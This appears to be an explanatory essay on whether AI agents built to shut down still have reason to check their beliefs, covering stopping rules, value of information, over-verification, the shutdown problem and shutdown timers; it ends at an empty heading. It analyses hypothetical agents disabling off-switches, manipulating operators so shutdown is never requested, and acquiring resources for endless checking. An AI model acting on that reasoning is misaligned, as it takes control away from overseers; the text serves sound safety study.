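# Whether agents built to shut down still have reason to check their beliefs about the world

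## What is a shutdown-conditioned agent, and what must it believe in order to stop?

A shutdown-conditioned agent is an artificial agent that permanently stops running once a stated condition holds, such as when it completes its job, when noon arrives, or when someone unplugs it. The designer can put the condition in the agent's goal, in its code or in the equipment around it. This design is appealing because a machine with a small job and a short working life has less opportunity to do damage than one that runs indefinitely with an open-ended aim.

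Such an agent also seems to have no reason to be curious. Imagine an office robot whose owner asks it to put a cup of coffee on her desk by noon and then switch itself off permanently. It could check many things, such as whether its clock runs fast, whether the office is real or a training simulation, and whether its off-switch works. But checking takes time and battery power, and most knowledge becomes useful later, when this robot won't be running, so it should fetch the coffee and stop.

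That intuition may well be right for many agents, but the word "once" in the definition raises a problem. A robot that stops once the coffee is on the desk has to determine whether the coffee is there, and it can rely only on its beliefs. If the belief that the coffee is there could be false, and the robot would then have failed by its own goal, checking again could be worth something to it even just before shutdown.

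### Goals, credences and expected utility

Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are whatever helps it achieve that. If a robot's final goal is to have coffee on the desk by noon, its instrumental goals might include finding the café and keeping its battery charged. Its reason to charge the battery is instrumental because it would not have that reason without the coffee goal.

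The robot's world model is the body of beliefs it has about its surroundings, the time, its own state and the effects of its actions. It holds these beliefs to a degree, and a credence is that degree, written as a probability between 0 and 1. An expected-utility maximiser scores each available action $a$ by adding up the values of the possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by the agent's credence that $a$ will lead to it,

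$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Say that coffee by noon is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0. If the robot has credence 0.9 that the near café is open and 0.97 that the far one is, and it has time for either, it walks to the far one.

The formula assigns no value to knowledge itself. This robot has reason to seek the truth only because better information can change its probabilities and so lead it to a choice with a higher score. Verification means using time or resources to learn whether a belief in the world model is true. An expected-utility maximiser treats it like any other action, weighing the time and resources it takes against its possible benefit.

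For readers who dislike talk of machines believing and wanting, the philosopher Elliott Thornley offers a weaker reading in *The Shutdown Problem*, on which the agent merely acts like it knows some things and wants others. This weaker reading is enough for the argument.

### Five stopping rules

A stopping rule is the condition under which the agent stops. Designers can choose from at least five, which differ a good deal in what the agent must believe in order to stop.

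| Stopping rule | When the coffee robot stops | Beliefs on which the stop relies |
|---|---|---|
| Success | When the coffee is on the desk | That the cup is there and holds coffee; that camera and memory are reliable |
| Deadline in true time | At noon | What time it really is, and so whether the clock is right |
| Credence threshold | When its credence in success reaches, say, 0.95 | Only its own credence, right or wrong |
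| Shutdown as the goal | As soon as it can bring this about | What counts as being off, and which actions lead there |
| Cut-off from outside | When someone or something else cuts the power | None |

An agent can't act directly on whether it has succeeded or what the true time is, only on evidence such as a camera image or a clock reading. The engineer therefore has to decide how that evidence leads to shutdown. She could wire the camera to the power supply, so that any image of a cup on a desk turns the robot off. The robot's beliefs then don't matter, and the success rule has in effect become an outside cut-off triggered by a cup detector. Or she could write the condition into the robot's goal and let the robot judge whether it has been met. Stopping is then one action among several, and the robot takes it only if it scores at least as well as carrying on. A shutdown timer, a reward scheme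 that penalises the agent for running after a set time, does this for deadlines. The puzzle about checking beliefs arises mostly for agents of this second kind.

A credence threshold is not quite the same as the success rule, because a robot with a threshold of 0.95 may follow it correctly and still stop while the desk is empty.

An agent whose goal is shutdown itself is fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off instead of doing any work, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a design that tries to avoid this problem by making shutdown the main goal, putting it out of the agent's reach, and giving the agent useful work as a secondary goal. A weak system can't reach the off-switch, so it does the work, whereas a system capable enough to break its containment uses that capability to turn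 itself off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose human wants it to shut down, but which comes to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps. This mechanism is hypothetical, but it shows that an agent can be aimed at its own shutdown and still have an incentive to keep running.

Thornley's example of an outside cut-off is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero presumably doesn't know that humans could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them if it did, so whether it stops depends only on what the humans want (a slight simplification, as Thornley admits). An agent that knows a cut-off is coming will also stop regardless of what it believes, but it can plan around the stop beforehand.

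### Outcomes, or reward while running

Two robots with the same stopping rule can value different things, and much of the argument about whether a robot has reason to check its beliefs depends on what it values.

Suppose that the robot shuts off at noon, a colleague tends to clear desks at 12:05, and the owner gets back at 12:10. If the robot values how the world turns out, its score depends on whether the owner finds coffee, even though it will be off by then. At 11:59 it therefore has a reason to leave a note on the cup or lock the door. If the robot values only the reward it receives while running, nothing the colleague does after noon can affect its score.

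The technical literature describes this as a difference in the utility function's input. A reinforcement-learning agent acts to collect a numerical reward, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) writes its utility as $u(h)=r_{|h|}$, meaning that the utility of a history $h$ is the reward in the latest observation. The alternative is to compute utility from the agent's model of the environment, so that it depends on what the agent believes about the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction by writing the true utility of a state $s$ as $u^*(s)$ and the reward the agent observes as $r=d_s(u^*(s))$, where $d_s$ stands for any distortion between the world and the reward signal. If the robot has altered its own sensor so that $d_s$ always returns 1, a robot that values observed reward gets the highest reward even when there is no coffee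 in the building.

A robot that values outcomes has reason to check whether its camera is accurate, but one that values observed reward only needs to predict what the camera will show next. Information about the cup is useful to the second robot only if the cup affects what the camera will show.

What does a reward-collecting agent make of being off? The mathematics here is odd. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The agent's value at time $t$, with its actions left out of the notation, is

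$$V=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k\sum_{e_{t:k}} r_k\,\nu(e_{t:k}),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the agent gives to that step, $\Gamma_t$ is a normalising constant and $\nu(e_{t:k})$ is the probability of receiving the percepts $e_t$ to $e_k$. If the agent may die, the probabilities of the continuing sequences add up to less than 1, and the missing probability contributes nothing to the sum. Martin and colleagues prove that for a value-maximising agent this is equivalent to entering a state from which it never leaves and in which every reward is 0.

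Everything then depends on which side of 0 the other rewards lie. Take a robot that expects ten more steps at 0.4 each, all weighted equally. Running is worth 4 and being off is worth 0, so it stays on. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Running is worth −6, being off is still worth 0, and the robot heads for the switch. In ordinary reinforcement learning such a shift leaves the agent's ranking of policies alone. Here it turns an agent that avoids certain death into one that seeks it, and Martin and colleagues prove both halves for an agent that knows its true environment. (They also warn that their agents are incomputable idealisations and that real ones may behave differently.)

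A further result concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. As AIXI goes on living, its estimate of the probability of dying tends to 0, whatever the true probability is. It only observes steps that it survives, so it never sees evidence to the contrary. It may still expect death from actions it hasn't taken, but an agent of this kind could be a poor judge of whether its end is near. That matters if any part of its stopping rule relies on this judgement.

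### Why an agent might stay on for the coffee

The coffee robot resembles a better-known one that the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes on a lecture slide. Russell's robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off-switch. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" has become the standard summary of why a machine with no survival instinct might resist shutdown.

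The general claim behind the remark is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including self-preservation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explained the point in terms of reasons. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

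*Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces a debate comment in which Russell describes a toy decision problem. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the agent off, and $q$ the chance that the agent succeeds if nobody interferes. The expected reward is $(1-p)q$ if the agent leaves the human alone and $q$ if it presses the button. The difference is $pq$, which is positive however small $p$ is, so the optimal agent presses the button.

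The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that pressing has no downside. If the downside is $c$, in the same units, the agent presses only when $pq>c$. The argument for endless checking has nearly the same structure, with a small leftover doubt in place of $p$, and it may also assume that checking has no downside.

Other qualifications apply. *No coffee if dead* adds that Russell's point holds by default, unless someone takes measures against it, and only for an agent aware enough to connect its own shutdown with the missing coffee. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future, so a goal that expires at noon gives the robot a reason to last until noon but no obvious reason to last longer. The philosopher Gallow, in an objection that *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes up, holds that randomly selected desires yield only biases towards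 particular choices, without any guarantee. *The Veto Variable* defends a form of convergence against him but concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have many final goals at once. Survival may serve one of them and hinder others, so we can't infer what the agent will do overall without knowing its goals and their weights. The same qualifications apply to checking. A robot that also values keeping its owner's electricity bill low may have some reason to look at the cup again but a stronger reason to save the power.

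### Accepting the rule and still wanting to check

The shutdown problem, as Thornley calls it, is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, but they are hard to meet together. To show why, Thornley gives the agent three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. The agent believes these lead to a pressed button with probabilities $g$, $f$ and $h$ respectively, where $f<g<h$. Under assumptions that look fairly innocuous, he proves that the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the button pressed. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. One proposed solution is to give agents preferences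 only between trajectories of the same length. Thornley stresses that the probabilities are the agent's beliefs, not objective chances, so an agent with a mistaken view of the button will act on that view.

Even when an agent accepts shutdown, the question of whether it has reason to check its beliefs remains. A coffee robot that accepts its rule has no wish to run past noon and leaves its button alone, but it may still have reason to find out whether noon has come and whether the cup is full. Thornley's first two conditions don't rule that out, and an ordinary test of obedience would not necessarily detect it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning an agent's trajectory into a shutdown test, measures whether the agent complies once a request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant, and one that spent its last hour re-examining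 a finished job and then obeyed would presumably score just as well.

In practice, checking and resisting can overlap. Suppose a robot is meant to shut down at noon, and when its clock reads noon it takes three minutes to compare it with another clock. If the first clock was fast, no harm is done. Otherwise the robot has run three minutes over, which looks like mild disobedience to someone watching. Whether it is disobedience depends on the definition. The one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* allows an agent to resist shutdown temporarily as long as it shuts down later. The paper also discusses a stricter standard, which requires the agent to shut down whenever someone asks.

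Designers sometimes want agents to keep checking their beliefs. In a 2015 framing of the problem, which Thorstad sets beside Thornley's, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons. An agent must find out that a button is broken before it can repair it.

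## Why would an agent that has finished its task go on checking?

Bostrom made the original argument in a footnote to the discussion of resource acquisition in *The Superintelligent Will*. He considers an agent that seems to have little use for extra resources because its only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximiser could use extra resources to test whether there really are 32 and whether each one meets the specification, and to fix any problems. It could then run more batches of tests. Each batch would be worth far less than the last, but the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources to test with, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

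*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. If the goal were at least a million, the agent could make a few thousand spares and worry less about the count. With an exact target, a single spare is a failure, so the agent has to count again. It might also worry that it hallucinated the whole production run, or that its memory of the run is false.

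He hedged both versions. The footnote applies only if further checking has no relevant downside for the agent, and in the book he claims only that carrying on would "quite possibly" always score higher than halting. Retellings can lose these hedges. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, the agent has made ten paperclips, and becoming more certain that it has made them is "always more valuable" than stopping. The notes list the case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense.

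Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gives a similar example based on a Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. In Yudkowsky's version, the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full at 1 pm and 0 if it isn't. The broomstick has reason to keep pouring even though the task looks bounded, with one cauldron, a deadline and a maximum score. It can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or a memory error may have left it with a false record. Another bucket makes a full cauldron very slightly more probable, so pouring scores higher than stopping. The same is true of every further bucket, up to the most effort the broomstick can exert.

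The broomstick responds to its doubt by repeating the job instead of checking the result. That makes sense if repeating the job can't spoil the result and uses nothing the agent values (the broomstick loses nothing by spilling water on the floor). An agent with an exact target has to check first. Both agents use resources to reduce the same small remaining chance of failure.

### The premises

Over-verification is continued checking of a finished task because some doubt always remains. The argument that a maximiser will do this needs five premises:

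1. The agent's credence that it has succeeded never reaches exactly 1.
2. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, however small the margin.
3. The time and resources that go into checking have no better use, and using them harms nothing the agent values.
4. The agent always has a further check available that would tend to come out differently if the task had failed.
5. If a check reveals a failure, the agent can still repair it.

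If all five assumptions hold, checking once more is always better than stopping. The conclusion no longer follows if any of them is false. For instance, an agent that can't repair a failure gains nothing by discovering it. A satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected result is good enough, can ignore a small remaining doubt.

The premise about credence is Cromwell's rule, on which no claim about the world should get a credence of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The reason for the rule lies in how evidence changes a credence. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$ is

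$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)},$$

so if $P(H)$ starts at 0 it stays at 0 whatever $E$ is, and a credence of 1 is just as immovable. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it no chance at all would have to remain unmoved when astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. In the same way, a coffee robot that was completely certain of the cup on the desk would stay certain while it watched a colleague carry the cup away.

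An agent that starts out uncertain cannot become certain by checking. Each check that finds no problem multiplies the odds of success by the probability of that result if the task succeeded, divided by its probability if the task failed. As long as a failed task could pass the check, this ratio is finite, so the odds stay finite and the probability of success stays below 1. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's 32 paperclips, makes this point about finite evidence. Lindley exempted logical truths from his rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1, but another commenter observes that an agent calculating pi to ten decimal places would have the same problem. Although the digits are a matter of logic, whether the agent has calculated them correctly is a question about the world.

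A program that stores its credence in success as an ordinary 64-bit number can't represent values arbitrarily close to 1, so after enough favorable evidence the credence rounds to 1 and the doubt disappears. Rounding isn't a dependable safeguard against further checking, because a programmer could instead store the probability of failure, which can shrink much further before it rounds to 0.

### What a check is worth

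The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts. If a check has possible results $E$, exactly one of which will occur, its value is

$$VOI=\sum_E P(E)\,\max_a EU(a\mid E)\;-\;\max_a EU(a).$$

The last term is the score of the best action the agent can choose now. The sum is the agent's average score if it first sees the result and then chooses the best action given that result.

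Suppose the coffee robot finds a cup with a lid on its owner's desk and has credence 0.5 that it is full. If the robot stops, it scores 1 if the cup is full and 0 if it's empty, so stopping has an expected score of 0.5. Pouring a fresh cup is certain to succeed but uses up coffee worth 0.1, so it scores 0.9. If the robot can't look inside the cup, it pours. If it can look first, half the time it finds a full cup and stops, scoring 1, and half the time it finds an empty one and pours, scoring 0.9. The average is 0.95, so looking is worth 0.05.

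The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information is never negative for an expected-utility maximiser that meets certain conditions. His question came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the action that the agent would choose without looking. The agent could look and then do $a^*$ regardless, and averaged over the possible results this scores exactly what $a^*$ scores now:

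$$\sum_E P(E)\,EU(a^*\mid E)=EU(a^*).$$

But the agent may also switch. After any given result, its best action scores at least as well as $a^*$, so the average of the best scores is at least $EU(a^*)$. The gain is positive if some result with a non-zero probability would make another action better than $a^*$, and zero otherwise. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the formulas for deciding now and for deciding after the experiment differ only in whether the maximum is taken before or after adding up over the results. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he wrote in the 1920s that appeared long after his death, contains the core of the proof.

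For an agent that has finished its task, $a^*$ is stopping. The theorem guarantees only that a free check won't lower the agent's expected utility, but the over-verification argument requires the check to raise it. That can happen only if some possible result would make the agent do something other than stop. The argument therefore depends on the check being able to reveal a failure and the agent being able to repair it.

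Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, such as "the cup is full", but a robot with a blurry camera learns nothing so definite. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, where an observation changes the agent's credence in a claim without taking it to 0 or 1. Skyrms goes further, dropping nearly every assumption about what the observation is like but keeping a condition of trust. If the agent supposes that it will later have a credence of 0.8 in some claim, its credence in that claim under that supposition must already be 0.8. This means the agent must expect its beliefs to change through learning, not corruption.

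### Information as a convergent instrumental goal

So far we have held the agent's goal fixed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its final goals, and uses an account of power to derive a result about information.

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches at the agent's choices and at chance events and ends in outcomes. Each plan for moving through the tree yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over those outcomes. One situation gives at least as much power as another if every lottery available in the second is also available in the first. To model ignorance about goals, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no assignment of utilities, and gives probability zero to indifference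 between all outcomes. The agent is then more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the situation with strictly more lotteries. The larger set never leaves it worse off, and for some utility functions the best lottery is available only in that set.

Acquiring free information fits this pattern. An agent that looks first can still carry out any plan it could before, by ignoring what it sees. It may also get new plans, such as "stop if the cup is full and fetch another if it's empty", which makes coffee more likely than stopping without looking. Free information therefore never shrinks the set of lotteries and often enlarges it. Tarsney concludes that the result covers the claim that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal, and notes that this is close to Good's theorem.

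Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness follow almost from the meaning of the words, since an ability that requires no sacrifice can hardly be a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for sacrifices, because an agent that expects to gain from a larger set of lotteries may give something up or run a small risk to get it. But he concedes that information is "never or almost never literally free", and that his ordering won't rank most real choices, because they open up some possibilities while closing others. Here too, convergence gives an agent an incentive but doesn't determine how strong it is. For a robot deciding whether to look at a cup again, the strength depends on how likely a failure still is and what the robot would give up by looking.

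### When a free look isn't worth taking

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without its conditions. Several of those conditions are directly relevant to an agent checking its own work.

A look is "free" only if it costs nothing, leaves the agent's options and utility function unchanged, and doesn't alter the thing the agent is looking at. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. Many ordinary tests also alter what they test, though to a lesser degree. Lifting the lid to check on coffee lets it cool, and an agent that bends each paperclip to test the wire will weaken some of them.

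The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly, which means that after learning $E$ its new credence in any claim $A$ will be its old $P(A\mid E)$. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that AI agents will have this certainty. Exact updating is NP-hard, so nobody knows a generally fast method for it, and approximating it is NP-hard too. An agent is also a physical system whose updating machinery can go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced one would presumably realise this. According to Neth, any non-zero chance of faulty updating means there is some situation in which a maximiser should turn down free information.

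The cup with the lid shows how. Let $q$ be the chance of a fault, and suppose first that the fault is in the camera, which then shows a full cup whatever is there. A robot that knows about the fault allows for it. After an image of a full cup its credence that the cup is full is $1/(1+q)$, and if $q$ is above 1/9 this is too low to justify stopping, so the robot pours fresh coffee whatever it sees. The look is then worth nothing, but it does no harm. Now suppose instead that the fault is in the robot's updating, so that looking may leave it convinced of a full cup whatever it sees. It will act on that conviction. Looking first is now worth

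$$(1-q)\times 0.95+q\times 0.5=0.95-0.45q,$$

which falls below the 0.9 that it gets by pouring blindly once $q$ exceeds 1/9. This robot should refuse to look.

Bostrom's agent, which worries about hallucinations and false memories, could doubt its past observations or its future ones. If it doubts its record of the production run, it has a reason to check the paperclips. That reason weakens, and may disappear, if the agent suspects that it will misread the result of any check without noticing. The over-verification argument therefore works best for an agent that distrusts its past observations but trusts its future ones.

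Other exceptions depend on how the agent makes decisions. Neth discusses agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may avoid information because the evidence could mislead it. For example, a false reading could make it throw away a good cup of coffee. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also avoid information. Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build either kind, since many people are averse to risk and ambiguity.

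The theorem can also fail when an agent's actions are evidence about the state of the world but don't cause it. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A psychologist has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if her test predicted that you would take it alone. She offers you a free peek inside the opaque box and warns that her predictions are also reliable for people who get this offer. If you judge an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it, you should decline. After peeking, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

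Finally, an agent can ask what someone thinks without letting them decide. Neth mainly criticizes the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model in which a robot that is unsure of a human's preferences has an incentive to let her switch it off, because it can learn what she wants from her decision. In one of his examples, a robot expects that booking a hotel for Alice would be worth 40 to her. If her answer always reflects her preferences, asking and obeying is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with a probability above about 1.2%, obeying is worth less than booking without asking. At 2%, the robot loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. By the same reasoning, a coffee robot might ask its owner whether the job is done and then keep checking after she says yes.

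### A worked example

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the agent, and its credence that it has succeeded is 0.99. The agent can run independent checks. Each check catches a failure with probability 0.9 and never gives a false alarm, and the agent repairs any failure it catches.

Before the first check the chance of a failure is 0.01. The check catches it nine times in ten, so it raises the probability of success, and with it the expected utility, by 0.009. A failure goes unnoticed with probability $0.01\times 0.1=0.001$, so a second check is worth a tenth as much as the first, and so on. With credence $p$ in success and detection rate $d$, check number $n$ is worth

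$$v_n=(1-p)\,d\,(1-d)^{n-1}.$$

| Check | Worth | Worth after a cost of 0.0005 | Credence in success if every check so far is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.0085 | 0.99899 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.999899 |
| 3 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 | 0.9999899 |
| 4 | 0.000009 | −0.000491 | 0.99999899 |

At a cost of 0.0005 per check the agent checks twice and stops. At no cost it never stops, since every entry in the "worth" column is positive however far down the table goes. (These are values as the agent sees them before it starts. After a clean first check, the second is worth 0.000908 instead of 0.0009, which changes nothing.)

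The number of checks jumps from two to infinity only when the cost per check is exactly zero. In this example, each tenfold cut in the cost adds just one check, and at a cost of one billionth per check, the agent runs seven. An agent with a very small but nonzero cost per check will therefore check somewhat more than people would like and then stop.

All the checks together are worth at most 0.01, because that is all the doubt the agent has left. The agent won't give up anything it values at more than 0.01, even for a perfect inspection. But this limit depends on what the agent values, and an agent that cares only about paperclips may place no value on a factory, a power grid or a person.

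An electricity bill gives an agent a reason to stop checking only if its goal counts electricity, or if an unpaid bill would stop it from repairing a failure. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimising. That may well be true, and it would give the owner a reason to shut the machine down even if the agent had no reason to stop. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests building in a penalty for using resources, which would also apply to the agent's helpers and would automatically make further checking unattractive past some point.

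Even an agent that cares only about its task may have reason to stop checking, because a check can spoil the result. If each check spoils a sound result with probability 0.0005, and the agent can't undo the damage, the numbers are almost the same as before and the agent stops after two checks. Large projects carry a similar risk. An agent that seized a factory to build better inspection equipment might provoke the owners into scrapping the paperclips, and after a few clean counts that could easily be more likely than a miscount.

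Free checks also create a problem when the goal includes stopping. Suppose the agent gets its reward only if the task has succeeded and it then switches itself off, however late. Ten checks followed by shutdown are better than nine, and eleven are better than ten, so no number of checks is best and the agent can't follow the rule "choose the best plan". If it always prefers one more check, it never switches off and gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. Bostrom's agent doesn't have this problem because its goal includes only the paperclips, so it loses nothing by running for ever.

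### False alarms

The assumption that checks never give false alarms favors checking. Suppose the agent again has the exact target, but a check gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Suppose also that acting on an alarm makes a bad batch good but a good batch bad, as when the agent adds a paperclip it thinks is missing. The agent should then act only if its credence in a failure is above one half. If that credence starts at 0.01, one alarm raises it to about 0.15, which is too low for the agent to act. A single check is therefore worth nothing to the agent, even though it carries information.

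Running two checks, however, can change what the agent does. If both raise an alarm, its credence in a failure rises to about 0.77 and it acts. This corrects a real failure with probability 0.0081 and ruins a good batch with probability 0.0025, so the pair is worth about 0.0056. Given the same beliefs and goal, an agent that values its checks one at a time will stop immediately, while one that plans further ahead will run at least two if they use few resources.

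### Repeating a check or finding a new one

The example also assumed that the checks were independent, which is hard to believe of an agent that keeps using the same camera and memory. We can split the 0.01 chance of failure into two parts. With probability 0.008, the agent has made an ordinary mistake, which each check has a 0.9 chance of revealing. With probability 0.002, the task has failed and a corrupted memory makes the result seem fine every time the agent checks with its usual equipment.

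Two looks reduce the ordinary part to 0.00008 but leave the 0.002 unchanged. A third look is worth only 0.000072. A separate instrument that catches both sorts of failure with probability 0.9 would be worth $0.9\times 0.00208$, or about 0.0019, which is 26 times as much. If each check carried a penalty of 0.0005, the agent wouldn't look again, but it would use the new instrument.

Repeating the same check therefore soon stops being useful, but the agent still has a reason to get evidence from another source. This may be harmless, as when a robot puts the cup on a scale or asks a colleague. But it could also lead an agent with a small job to seek more resources, because an agent that deeply doubted its own hardware would want hardware without the same flaw. A robot that starts buying sensors for this reason needs closer monitoring than one that only keeps looking at the cup.

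One comment on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests a different shared flaw. After a few good images, the machine would mainly be uncertain whether these objects are what the user meant by paperclips. A camera can't resolve that, so a well-built machine would ask the user. This makes sense if the machine's goal refers to what the user meant. If the goal instead contains a fixed test for a paperclip, the user's opinion is useful only as evidence about whether the objects pass that test.

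### The last useful moment

Information has value only while the agent can still act on it. In Tarsney's terms, an agent that no longer exists has one lottery left, which is whatever will happen without it, and no discovery can give it another. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which swims about as a larva looking for a suitable rock. Once it has cemented itself to one, it has little further use for complex information processing and digests part of its own brain.

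A planned shutdown therefore gives the agent a reason to investigate earlier, but no reason to investigate what it will be too late to change. A robot that could look at the cup at any time next week can leave the matter open, but one that will switch off at noon has to settle its doubts in the morning, perhaps by doing checks it would otherwise have postponed.

Checking stops being useful before shutdown. If the robot stops at time $T$, a check takes $k$ minutes and a repair takes $r$ minutes, the last check worth starting begins at $T-k-r$. For example, if inspecting the cup takes two minutes, fetching another coffee takes fifteen, and shutdown is at noon, the last useful inspection starts at 11:43. At 11:50 the robot may be just as unsure about the cup, but unless a quicker repair is available, such as a jug in the kitchen, checking can't help and the robot might as well switch off early.

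An agent that stops on success decides for itself when to stop, and each extra check delays that stop. An agent with the same doubts but a fixed deadline does a burst of checking that tapers off before the end, provided it knows how much time it has left.

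## What does the agent do if its clock may be wrong?

A deadline limits an agent's checking only if the agent can tell roughly when the deadline is. If it can't tell, its behavior depends on what happens to its reward after the deadline. The reward may simply end, or the designer may add a penalty for still running.

### The shutdown timer

A shutdown timer uses a penalty. The version discussed here comes from an online proposal whose author doubted that the idea was new. It relies on a reward that depends on the time. Theorists often assume that a given state of the world is worth the same whenever the agent reaches it, apart from a steady discount for delay. But if the agent has a clock and its rewards are suitably bounded, the designer can vary them over time almost at will. The utility of a history $h$ that starts at time $t_0$ is then

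$$U(t_0,h)=\sum_{t\ge t_0}R_t(h(t)),$$

where $h(t)$ is what happens at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the reward rule in force at that step. Such an agent is still consistent over time. Whatever it plans in the morning for the afternoon, it will still want to do in the afternoon (unless it learns something new), so it has no reason to rewrite its later goals.

The designer can therefore join two reward functions end to end. One pays for the task during the first $\tau$ steps, at a rate between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per step. The other takes over at the deadline. It pays 0 if the agent is off and $-K$ if it is still running, where

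$$K=C\,\tau\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

and $C$ is a number greater than 1. Since $\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ is the largest difference that the agent's choices can make to its task reward, the penalty is $C$ times everything at stake in the task.

It follows that an optimal agent is off by the deadline with probability at least $1-1/C$. To see why, suppose that the best plan leaves a chance $q$ of still running at the deadline, and that $q$ is greater than $1/C$. The plan collects at most $\tau r_{\max}$ from the task and expects to lose $qK$, so its score is at most

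$$\tau r_{\max}-qK\;<\;\tau r_{\max}-\frac{K}{C}\;=\;\tau r_{\min}.$$

But a plan that is certain to shut the agent down in time never incurs the penalty, and it gets a reward of at least $\tau r_{\min}$ even if the agent does the task as badly as possible. That plan would score higher than the one assumed to be best, which is a contradiction.

For example, a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes and earns up to 1 unit a minute has $C=10$. The penalty is 100, and the proof guarantees that the robot is off in time with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee is this low because it allows for the robot having all ten units at stake in a single gamble. When the robot is only deciding whether to fold for one more minute, it can gain at most 1 unit, so folding is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 1% to the risk of overrunning.

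The proof assumes that the agent knows what step it is on and that some available plan is certain to shut it down. The proposal's author conceded that cosmic rays make the second assumption slightly false, and a commenter objected that it violates Cromwell's rule against certainty about empirical claims. Doubt about the off-switch is a separate problem from doubt about the clock. The proof also covers only optimal agents. Training usually produces an approximation of one, which might pursue a goal without any time limit in situations unlike those in training.

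The timer is easier to build than the shutdown button in Thornley's problem because nobody has to press anything. The agent can neither prevent nor hasten the deadline, but it may still resist people who want to stop it earlier. Suppose the laundry robot could spend two of its ten minutes making itself safe from interruption. It would then earn 8 units for certain, compared with an expected $10(1-p)$ if it only folded laundry and had a chance $p$ of losing everything to an early shutdown. Securing itself is the better choice if $p$ is above 20%. However, if taking over the world needs at least a day, a robot with ten minutes has no reason to begin. For an agent with an unlimited future, even a tiny chance of shutdown threatens an enormous amount of reward.

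### Does doubt make it run late or stop early?

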